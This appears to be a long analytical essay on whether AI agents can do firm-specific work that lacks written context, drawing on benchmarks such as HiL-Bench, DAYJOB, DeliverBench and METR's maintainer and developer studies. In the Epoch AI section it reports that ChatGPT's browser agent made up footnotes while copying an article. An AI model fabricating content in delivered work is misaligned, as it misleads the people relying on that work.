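Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by adapting 300 tasks from existing benchmarks to hide information that an agent could not recover on its own. Half the tasks ask the agent to change the code of a real software project, and half ask it to answer a question by querying a database. Annotators removed or muddled three to five facts in each task. One question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick, and another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The agent could question a simulated colleague,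 a language model that had the missing facts and supplied one whenever the agent asked about it.

This table shows the share of tasks that each model solved within three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
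| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The benchmark's design makes a large drop in scores almost inevitable. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never solved it without the hidden facts and at least one model usually solved it with them, and an agent had to recover every fact to succeed. Opus 4.6 recovered 61% of the hidden facts in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of recovering each of four facts, it would recover all four in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and do so at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks. The 36% is close to its actual score, so an agent that asks about most of what it needs can still fail most of the tasks.

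The other models were worse at asking questions. GPT-5.4 recovered only 23% of the hidden facts in the database tasks because it rarely asked any. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 59%, but almost two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant, which would annoy a real colleague.

When the researchers let Opus 4.6 read the database questions but not open the databases, it recovered 11% of the hidden facts instead of 61%. Apparently an agent, like a person, often has to start the work to find out what it needs to know, so a manager who writes a brief beforehand will probably miss some of the questions that come up.

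The simulated colleague had every answer and was always available, but the human resources employee settling service dates after a merger would first have to work out whether to ask the consultant, the benefits administrator or a former employee.

### Offices made of files

Employees often look things up instead of asking. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this by giving them a short request and a folder of files. Professionals created its 130 healthcare and finance tasks for the AI data company Surge AI. The requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks. The folders contain about 20 files in healthcare and 26 in finance, compared with one file per task in GDPval's public set. The shortest healthcare request asks only for "a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M", a meeting at which clinicians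 review deaths and complications.

The folders include clutter, such as a nursing facility's fire-drill records, and outdated information. In one task, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a screenshot shows a later chat message in which the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%. An employee might remember the change.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of its attempts at the healthcare tasks and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra passed 11.6% in healthcare and 21.5% in finance, and the median of the 30 set-ups tested passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and a typical task has about 50. If meeting 90% were enough, Opus 5.5 would pass 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. However, Finley and colleagues don't weight the criteria by importance, so work that meets 90% of them could still miss the main point.

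One finance task was to decide whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. Somebody had entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appeared to be worth $26 million. A screenshot in the folder showed the correct unit. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors totaling $132,000 and recommended holding the reports, but it missed the large error.

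In a healthcare task, a clinician asks for a quick look at lab results before sending home a patient with what looks like Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that usually gets better. The notes also mention neck pain and slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery and a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol considered a possible vascular cause in its reasoning, then concluded, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary". It had the information it needed but deferred to the clinician.

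Finley and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with long briefs, so their scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the short requests. The tasks are also long, taking professionals an estimated 14 to 17 hours on average.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison. Its 130 tasks come from 35 occupations and are based on a survey of which duties workers would like to hand over to AI. In the harder half, the agent has to reconcile files that may contradict each other and often has to search the web. The easier half covers the same occupations, but the supplied files contain everything the agent needs and conflict less. Models scored 26 to 31 points higher on the easier half, partly because those tasks have fewer reasoning steps and fewer documents to produce.

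Two benchmark tasks for reporters differ in whether someone has already prepared the material. The GDPval task provides a packet of sources to turn into an edited article. In the task from Li and colleagues' benchmark, the reporter has to compare several years of water-quality data with government guidance and surveillance data to find the communities most at risk, which is roughly the work of putting the packet together.

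GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 on GDPval and 38.9 on the harder half of this benchmark, but the scores are not directly comparable because GDPval's is a rate of wins and ties and the other is an average share of rubric points. Within the harder half, the best models did worst on management tasks. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 30.5 on these and 42.7 overall, although only a few of the 65 tasks are about management.

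### When the context keeps changing

In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents over the course of a project. They worked with 13 professionals to reconstruct 11 real projects, such as a refinancing and an audit, as 150 smaller tasks. Almost two-thirds of the files arrive after the project has started, and simulated clients comment on drafts. Each task builds on the agent's earlier work, including any mistakes.

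Claude Opus 5 averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the smaller tasks and 65.0 on the finished package. All seven systems the researchers tested scored 11 to 19 points lower on the finished package. Graders hold the package to extra requirements, such as agreement between its files, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

Those requirements matter to a client, though. In one project, new feedback corrected a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in a note but left the old figure in the schedule used for the calculations. In the audit, all seven systems addressed the reviewer's comments directly, but only four carried the changes through to the other documents they affected.

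Nobody had withheld information in these cases, so writing everything down would not have prevented the errors. The agents also sometimes repaired their own work. In one project, Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook, noticed during the next task that it was missing, and rebuilt it with 3,327 rows of transactions.

### How much like an office?

Somebody who knew the answer prepared the files for these tests. Reviewers checked that the folders in Finley and colleagues' benchmark contained enough to do the work. A similar test for the appliance company's customer service representative might include five years of both customers' tickets and a spreadsheet of returned parts. A good agent could connect the hotel chain's complaint with the spreadsheet. It could not learn about a fault that nobody had recorded, and a fair test could not require it to.

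TheAgentCompany, an earlier benchmark, simulates a software company with internal websites and co-workers. Simulated co-workers add interaction that files lack, but they have no reason to hide a mistake or protect a budget, as real ones might. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scripted clients don't fully capture open-ended conversations or live business decisions. Li and colleagues say their benchmark does not cover real-time collaboration or long-term work within an organisation, and they strongly advise against using it to decide whether AI can replace workers.

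Simulated work can also be harder than real work. Agents in Finley and colleagues' tests could not ask questions, though any employee could have asked whether the share price was in cents or rand. Hidden problems are probably more common in a benchmark than in an ordinary week, because tasks without them would reveal less about the models. Most fund reports don't contain a price that is wrong by a factor of 100, so an AI that misses such errors might still handle most reports acceptably. But a single mistake of that size could cost more than the AI had saved.

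### Would the maintainers accept it?

Task descriptions also tend to leave out an organisation's own standards. In open-source software, outsiders can propose changes to a program, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them (make them part of the program). METR (2026) used this arrangement to compare automated tests with maintainers' judgement.

METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes that AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know who had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score when judging the AI's work.

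After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than when automated tests did. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which has little to do with local standards. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

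METR does not think this shows a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human contributors usually get to revise their work. METR also expects better prompting to fix many of the problems.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tasks in such benchmarks come from projects where maintainers and contributors often discussed a change at length, so the tests may require details settled in that discussion but missing from the task description. An AI that fails such a test may still have written good code. This seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified, since METR's maintainers checked 27 problems and found acceptable code that had failed the tests for only one.

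To test local standards directly, someone has to write them down. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 open-source developers to define what makes a change "mergeable" in their own projects. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task. That includes time spent designing the task, but it gives some idea of how long it can take to specify what insiders know.

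Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are weighted, and any change that fails an essential criterion gets zero, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes. Cognition says that, in its experience with Devin, models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. It sells a product meant to help with this, but its benchmark results are consistent with the claim.

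### Helping people who already know the context

If missing context is the problem, AI might do better as an assistant to someone who has it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

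This result surprised many people, including METR's own researchers. One possible explanation is that the developers knew their projects so well that explaining things to the AI and checking its work took longer than doing the work themselves. The trial doesn't show whether that was the cause.

In February, METR (2026) reported results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, but the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

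METR considers these estimates unreliable because of selection. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, so it thinks the true speed-up is likely larger. This selection is the opposite of the benchmarks', because the developers left out work they expected AI to do best.

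People report much larger gains when asked directly. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubts the size of these gains, partly because its first trial showed that people's estimates of their own speed-up can be badly wrong.

### One researcher's own job

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks, mostly from their own work.

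| Task | What happened | Researcher's forecast for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters | Claude Code made a working site, but its results were often wrong and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from survey data | After about 40 comments on Claude Opus 4.5's drafts, the researcher would still rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
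| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | Claude struggled to copy and paste; ChatGPT's browser agent copied the text to Substack but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Missing context explains only part of these failures. The researcher thought Opus 4.5 knew too little about their writing preferences, but also blamed its data analysis and graphs. Moving the article takes a person about two hours and needs almost no judgement, but the agents failed because they were bad at operating a web browser.

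This is one person's assessment of how well AI can do their own job, with no blind grading and only modest effort to get the best out of the models. The researcher deliberately chose tasks that would be relatively difficult for AI. Developers have released much better models since the test in February 2026, so the specific failures are probably out of date.

### Missing access or missing ability?

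In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and co-writers who disagree about AI's long-term future had already argued in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) that high benchmark scores do not mean AI can automate real work. They expected AI systems to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029 because of rare but persistent errors.

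The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. In METR's study of code changes, models' scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores on automated tests. But this difference was only weakly significant, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

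Scores on vaguer tasks are also rising quickly. On Finley and colleagues' finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 21.5%. In healthcare, Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% and Opus 5.5 passed 24.7%. But these tasks have rubrics, and nobody has a rubric for whether the appliance company should lower its discount threshold to 30 machines, so a growing gap on the most open-ended work would be hard to detect.

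A common reply is that AI systems can use context but lack access to it, so the gap will close as firms connect them to their files and staff. The evidence partly supports this. The models that failed Trinh and colleagues' tasks usually solved them when given all the facts, and METR expects feedback and better prompts to help with code. Few of these tests included the old tickets and past code reviews that an AI inside a firm could read.

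But in several of the tests, the AI had access to the information it needed and didn't use it. The agents in Trinh et al. could ask a colleague but often didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol had the screenshot with the correct currency unit, and GLM 5.2 had written down the corrected payment itself. More files would not have fixed these failures, because the AI didn't notice that something was missing or didn't follow through on what it knew.

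Models can get better at noticing missing context. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model by rewarding it for asking useful questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work. Opus 5.5's lead over older models on Finley and colleagues' tasks also suggests that newer models are getting better at this, although those scores reflect many other skills.

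An employee who already has the context has an advantage that a capable newcomer lacks. A new hire would also miss some of these problems, and the suppliers' staff in the German outsourcing projects needed months of explanation. So an AI's lower scores without context don't show that it would do worse than a person in the same position. They do show that a pass rate measured with full context overestimates how well an AI would do when it starts work in a firm without that context, at least until the firm or the AI makes up for the missing context.

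## Do the reasons for keeping work in-house also hold back an AI?

The appliance company might never pay a stranger to decide which complaints reach the manager, but it might let an AI decide. Concluding that AI can't do certain work because firms don't outsource it assumes that whatever stops a firm from using an outsider also stops it from using an AI. That assumption is fair for an AI that sees only a written brief, as in most work benchmarks. It is less safe for an AI with ongoing access to the firm's files, email and chat, which is in some ways closer to an employee than to a supplier.

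Theories of the firm suggest several reasons for keeping work in-house. The last column of this table is a judgement, because researchers have rarely measured these obstacles separately.

| Reason to keep work in-house | With an outside contractor | With an AI that can read the firm's files and messages | Does it still apply to the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the brief | The firm has to write down most of what the contractor needs | The AI can look up whatever the firm has recorded | Much less |
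| Cost of learning the firm | It takes months, and the knowledge leaves with the contractor | Reading the files takes minutes, but the AI learns little from doing the work | Partly |
| Confidentiality | The contractor sees the papers for one project | The AI may see nearly everything | Yes, perhaps more |
| Measuring quality | The firm cannot write a contract for what it cannot measure | The firm cannot easily check the work, and developers cannot easily train for it | Yes |
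| Exploitation by a supplier | A contractor who knows the firm can raise the price | The firm can switch to another AI cheaply | Less, for now |
| Someone accountable | The firm can refuse to pay, or sue | Someone inside the firm has to answer for the result | Yes, perhaps more |
| Constant small adjustments | Each change may need a negotiation | Changing an instruction costs very little | Much less |

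### Briefs, changes and suppliers

A contractor on a fixed price will want more money when the client changes its mind, and Tadelis gives this as one reason to employ people instead. Many firms pay for AI by usage, so a change of mind costs them only the extra computing. If the directors move the discount threshold from 50 machines to 40 and then to 30 in the same week, an AI can redo the analysis each time without anyone renegotiating.

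That covers changes somebody asks for. An AI could catch a problem nobody had asked about, as Baldwin's mould-maker did, only if the firm had connected it to the right measurements and let it act on them.

Access to the files also shortens the brief, since the AI can look up the order history that a consultant would have to request. The firm still has to write some things down, but these instructions are worth more because every copy of the AI can use them. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, see this as a basic difference from offshoring, which gives a firm more people, each of whom can apply their knowledge only when they have time. In Baldwin's terms, the mundane transaction costs are the same but are spread over more work.

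Firms also worry about depending on a supplier who can later raise the price. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, that AI customers don't have this problem yet, because a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If models could keep learning from their work after release, which is called continual learning, changing supplier would be like firing an employee with months of knowledge of the firm, and the AI company could charge more. The advance that would do most to help an AI learn how a firm works would therefore also give the firm a reason not to rely on it.

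### Secrets, quality and blame

An AI that can read all of a company's messages can read its HR complaints, salary negotiations and customers' confidential documents. A contract with the AI supplier may keep these from leaking out, but the company also has to keep them from employees who shouldn't see them.

Confidential material is hard to separate from the rest once the two are mixed. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how workers' know-how builds up in prompts, saved examples and logs, alongside client names and figures. Unless the firm has recorded where each item came from and how secret it is, public references and confidential client work can end up together in the store that the AI searches. Removing the confidential details may also remove what makes a record useful. For example, a record of why a representative made an exception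 for a customer in hardship is not much use without the customer's circumstances.

An AI isn't paid, so it doesn't have the motive that Holmström and Milgrom's worker has for neglecting unmeasured duties. Once a firm has found one copy reliable, it can also run more, which is easier than judging each new job applicant. But work that is slow or difficult to judge is harder to train AI agents to do, because developers now train them largely by having them attempt tasks many times and rewarding success.

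In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that this method needs tasks that developers can both check and repeat. Building a business and winning a court case meet neither condition, because the result may take months or years and nobody can run a thousand attempts side by side. The discount policy has the same problem. The feature that keeps such work in-house therefore also deprives AI of practice at it. Of the seven reasons, this one best supports the inference from "not outsourced" to "not automatable". AI companies are betting that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest, but Patel calls this an open empirical question.

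Accountability may be a bigger obstacle for an AI than for a contractor. If a consultant gives negligent advice about discounts, the company can refuse to pay, sue, or hire someone else next time. An employee can lose a bonus or a job. None of this works on an AI, so the blame falls on whoever put it in charge, and that person will probably want to check its decisions. If a person has to approve each one, the AI is only assisting, however good it is. An AI is also a poor substitute for some outsiders, such as auditors. Firms hire outside auditors partly for their independence, and an AI that the audited firm sets up and controls would not be independent.

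### If a free assistant could not help

People disagree most about whether an AI can learn how a particular firm works. The pseudonymous writer Gwern approached this question from the other side in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, an essay written when Claude 3.5 and o1-preview were among the best models. The argument has five steps.

1. Someone tries an AI system, finds that it saves no time, and concludes that the AI isn't capable enough.
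2. Handing work to anyone takes effort, though, because somebody has to explain the task, supply the background and check the result.
3. To separate these explanations, the person can imagine giving the task to a capable human who works for free, communicates only by email and has amnesia.
4. If that assistant would not save time either, the trouble cannot be that the AI is artificial. It must come from the task, or from how the person has organised the work around it.
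5. Most people would find little for such an assistant to do. How much they use AI therefore depends largely on how far they are willing to rearrange their work, and is a poor measure of what AI can do.

Gwern adds that some companies that supply remote assistants make new clients take a short course on how to use one.

The essay's main example is a short piece Gwern wrote about why cats suddenly bite people who are petting them. Gwern valued it at about $100 and thought the advice of several language models had contributed less than 5% of that. But the idea fits in one sentence, and most of the supporting material was already in Gwern's notes. An AI that could search the notes, imitate the style and insert the finished text in the right place could probably have written the piece. Gwern would have paid $100 for it and has perhaps ten such ideas a month, or $1,000 a month, but actually spent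 about $50 on AI.

The test is more useful for finding obstacles than for measuring ability. If a free human could not help, an AI might still fail once the obstacle was gone. An AI may also help where the human could not, because it can search thousands of notes in seconds. Gwern's cat essay is an example, since a human assistant working by email could not have absorbed the notes and the style.

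Patel (2025) raises a more serious objection in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, which is that models forget what they learn between sessions. Patel describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these short, self-contained text tasks. Patel still hired people, because the podcast's editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked. No amount of work on the instructions produced the same improvement in a model. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and giving written notes on their mistakes to the next beginner.

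If Patel is right, Gwern's assistant is a poor stand-in for a real one, because an assistant with a memory might take up more time than they save in the first month and still be indispensable by the end of the first year.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that firms' low use of AI is evidence that it lacks ability. Firms hire people all the time, even though training them is expensive and good applicants are hard to tell from bad ones. An AI as capable as a person should be easier to take on, since it could read the firm's messages and documents in minutes and every copy would be as good as the first. Patel argues that if such an AI existed, firms would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on it.

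Gwern and Patel are partly asking different questions. Gwern asks whether a model could do a piece of work if someone arranged the work to suit it, while Patel asks whether a model could join a firm and become good at a job, as a new employee does. Low use of models is weak evidence on Gwern's question and better evidence on Patel's. Work benchmarks are close to Gwern's question because the people who built them arranged the work, but estimates of how automatable jobs are depend at least partly on the answer to Patel's.

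Patel has since become more optimistic about AI. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. People at Anthropic were already more optimistic in 2025. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei thought continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and that researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come.

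### Learning what nobody wrote down

Even an AI that learns quickly needs something to learn from. Tacit skills are hard to automate because programmers cannot write rules for a skill that the people who have it cannot describe. The economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox". In a 2014 paper, he discussed two ways around it. One is machine learning, in which a computer infers the rules from examples. The other is to simplify the surroundings so that the machine needs less judgement, as in a warehouse where robots carry shelves to people who pick out the goods.

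With enough examples, machine learning can in principle capture both knowledge that people haven't bothered to write down and knowledge that they can't put into words.

There are usually enough examples of a trade's skills to train an AI on. Sendfull's *What AI Can (and Can't) Automate* gives the example of an online checkout page. A model trained on thousands of them can produce a tasteful one, because good taste in checkout pages mostly means following conventions. The model is less useful when the right answer is unusual and makes sense only given local circumstances. Examples of how a particular firm works are mostly found in that firm's own records.

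### The customer-support study

The best-known evidence that a model can learn from such records comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, economists who studied a company whose agents gave technical support to business customers. The company introduced a GPT-based assistant, trained on the conversations of successful agents, that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those who did not.

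In the 2023 version of the study, which covered 5,179 agents, novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more problems an hour with the assistant. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, also reports that customers' messages became more positive, fewer agents quit, and the most skilled agents gained little. In the version published in 2025, the average gain across all agents was 15%.

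Less-skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones in their conversations, which suggests that the gains came from the assistant spreading the skilled agents' know-how. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. So a model can pass at least some of a firm's unwritten know-how between employees, without anyone interviewing the best agents or asking them to write a manual, and this helps new staff learn the firm faster.

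This evidence is limited because the agents stayed responsible for every conversation, so the study measured assistance. The company also had nearly ideal conditions for learning from its staff, since it recorded every conversation and could count how many problems each agent solved. Those same conditions make support work easy to outsource. Deciding which complaint to send to a manager leaves much thinner records and may happen only a few times a week.

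*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba with similar but more mixed results. Customer service agents with an AI assistant replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, and customers rated the service more highly. But customers contacted support again about as often as before, and the assistant may have disrupted the work of the best agents.

### What engineers had to explain

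In a 2008 paper, the organisational researchers Paul Leonardi and Diane Bailey studied a firm that sent engineering tasks from the United States and Mexico to its engineers in India. Much of the work arrived as computer models and other digital files. The engineers in India had the right education and knew the software, but they had trouble interpreting the files because these depended on knowledge that the senders had never spelled out.

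The engineers who sent the work adapted by defining requirements in more detail, monitoring progress, fixing work that came back wrong, choosing more carefully which tasks to send to whom, and checking quality before passing the results on. So the unwritten knowledge could be made explicit to a useful degree, but only because somebody kept working at it. Senders viewed the arrangement more favorably when a coordinator from India worked at their site and took over these chores.

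An AI that receives a firm's files is in much the same position as the engineers in India. It may know the software and the trade but not why a colleague omitted one part from the model. But the people sending the work would not have to repeat their explanations whenever an engineer left.

### Agents with a memory

Firms can already give an AI such explanations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools for writing "skills", packages of instructions, examples and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. An agent can also keep notes between sessions or search the firm's documents.

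Ekelhart and colleagues describe how such a system could reuse one correction. A support agent replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with an approved hardship exception. The software logs both versions, and a quality team turns the better one into an example that the AI can look up. The firm can then use the two versions to train an "adapter", a small add-on that changes how the model behaves, and carry the adapter over to its next assistant. By this stage, nobody can easily separate out the contribution of the agent, who may have left the company long before.

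Little research has directly measured how much better agents do a job after months of this. Patel gives a reason to doubt written notes. When a session with Claude Code grows too long, the software compresses it into a summary, and the model sometimes undoes an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for it. Stored information also helps only if the agent uses it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not always do so in the office-folder tests.

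Another approach is to keep everything in the model's working memory. People often say that new employees take six months to become productive, so perhaps an AI could hold six months of work there. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token (a word or part of a word). An hour of video comes to about a million tokens, so a recorded meeting of that length would take about 320 gigabytes. Text is far more compact, and newer designs store it more efficiently, but holding a whole job would still take a lot of memory.

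The remaining option is to change the model itself, which needs a lot of data. The code editor Cursor does this with the model that suggests programmers' next edits, but that model handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal. A single appliance company receives far fewer complaints than that.

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) used US Census Bureau surveys and found that 49% of the firms using AI intensively did their own AI research and development, which suggests that many heavy users did not simply buy it ready-made. But among firms that tried AI, only about 9% said that access to data held them back, and 8% said that data quality did. Most of these answers are from before firms had adopted modern chatbots, so they are a weak guide to what firms need now.

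### Knowledge that stays out of reach

Some knowledge never enters the records, such as what the representative hears over lunch about a failing part. Employers are recording more than they used to. In a 2024 OECD survey, about 90% of American firms reported monitoring their workers in some way, and 55% monitored the content of their communications. But a recording of what somebody typed may not show why they typed it.

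Some know-how is also held by a group, so a firm couldn't capture it by recording one person. In *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, Serôdio describes how chipmakers such as TSMC and Intel can open a new plant with the same equipment and written procedures as an old one, yet start with a lower share of working chips, sometimes by tens of percentage points. Experienced engineers have learned which pattern of defects on a wafer points to which fault, and that knowledge is spread across teams, so the new plant has to rebuild much of it.

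Other knowledge goes out of date, as the bank's borrowing rate did in the office-folder test. Chequer and colleagues include this in an economic model in which firms automate with data that their own workers generate. They simulate 20 years in which data goes out of date 90% more slowly, the cost of adopting AI falls by 90%, and exposure to AI rises ninefold. Long-run unemployment still stays below 6.5%, partly because firms still need workers as a source of data. The model assumes that AI depends on workers' data, so the result does not test that assumption. The model's estimates also come from early adopters.

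Workers may also keep what they know to themselves. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, surveyed 1,039 employed Americans, and more than 80% said they had know-how about clients and about managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents. In the paper's model, the firm trains an AI on the knowledge workers reveal this year, and a worker's pay next year depends on how much they add beyond what the firm could produce with that AI and without them. Suppose a worker produces 100 and splits the added output evenly with the firm. The worker gets 50 if the AI could produce nothing, and 20 if it could produce 60. Workers who expect this will hold back now, which lowers output this year and makes the AI worse. In some cases even the firm ends up worse off than if the AI had never existed.

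In an experiment from a later version of the paper, 971 people watched a video about AI, and half saw a version explaining that records of workers' behaviour can train AI. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for permission to use their past survey answers. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of those who saw the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others. These participants earn money from their survey answers, though the answers are not professional know-how.

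Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, came closer to real work by giving 61 professionals a simulated problem from their own field, such as a customer who wants a bigger discount than the salesperson is allowed to approve. Participants made a decision, explained it in writing and discussed it with simulated co-workers, and a language model turned all this into a draft skill. Of the 31 participants told that human professionals would reuse the material, 30 agreed to share it, compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI systems would reuse it. People who agreed to AI reuse were less willing to include their conversations than their finished work, partly because conversations contain sensitive information.

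Most people in both experiments still shared, but the second had a small sample, and nobody's job was at stake in either. A firm that needs one experienced person's knowledge is also in trouble if that person refuses.

### Changing the work to suit the AI

Firms can reduce several of these obstacles by changing how people work. Gwern argues in *Automation As Colonization Wave* that firms have built their processes around human workers and must redesign them to benefit from automation. An organisation with many gaps that only an AI could fill would have failed long ago, so today's firms have few such gaps. That would make the early gains from AI look small even if the eventual gains were large.

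The appliance company might redesign the work so that representatives enter every reported fault in a shared log with the part number, and salespeople record each discount exception and the reason for it. Even without a better model, an AI could then notice that the hotel chain's part is failing elsewhere, or report which exceptions led to more orders.

Redesign has drawbacks too. Representatives would spend more time filling in the log, and some would fill it in badly. Gwern notes that an employee's career may depend on nobody reading certain data, and that a department may protect its territory by guarding its data from anyone who asks, human or AI. With earlier technologies such as steam power, new organisations often had to replace the old ones, which took decades.

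If a firm does redesign its work, more of it will resemble a benchmark task, with the context written down and a result that somebody can check. Benchmark scores would then be a better guide to the firm's work, but only to the redesigned work, and they don't measure how much the redesign would cost.

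## How does a score on tasks translate into a figure for a whole job?

Even after a redesign, most jobs will include hours of work that look nothing like a benchmark task. A pass rate doesn't cover those hours, so a figure for the whole job also needs an estimate for them.

The formula for the work that the Remote Labor Index's rules exclude also applies to a job's hours. If *w* is the share of those hours that resembles the benchmark, *p* is the AI's pass rate on that share, and *q* is its pass rate on the rest, then the share of the job's hours that AI could do is *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*.

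Using *p* as the figure for the whole job therefore gives an error of (1 − *w*)(*p* − *q*). If the two rates are equal, *p* is correct for the whole job even though the benchmark left out most of it.

### One week at the appliance company

Suppose a customer service representative spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on call records, standard letters and claim forms, which would be easy to turn into benchmark tasks. Then *w* is 0.4. In the illustrative figures below, the two values of *p* are close to recent scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but the values of *q* are invented.

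| | *p* | *q* | Hours AI could do | Figure for the job | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, weak on the rest | 0.80 | 0.20 | 17.6 of 40 | 0.44 | 36 points too high |
| Low score, better on the rest | 0.16 | 0.30 | 9.8 of 40 | 0.244 | 8.4 points too low |

The first row shows the selection argument, and the second shows the opposite possibility, that the benchmark consists of specialist projects harder than the representative's ordinary work.

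Tests of missing context suggest that *q* is often low, but nobody has measured it for a whole job. If *p* is 0.8, the figure for the job could be anywhere from 0.32 (if *q* is 0) to 0.92 (if *q* is 1). If *p* is 0.16, the range is 0.064 to 0.664. Both ranges include 0.5, so two benchmark scores that differ by a factor of five could give the same figure for this job. Raising the benchmark score by ten points raises the job's figure by only four points, while raising the estimate of *q* by ten points raises it by six.

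The formula also needs a pass rate weighted by hours, but benchmarks usually count tasks. If the representative's 16 hours consist of 20 half-hour tasks and three two-hour tasks, an AI that does all the short ones and none of the long ones passes 87% of the tasks but covers 62.5% of the hours.

### When tasks depend on each other

A weighted average values each hour of work independently, but in many jobs the value of one task depends on how well the others are done.

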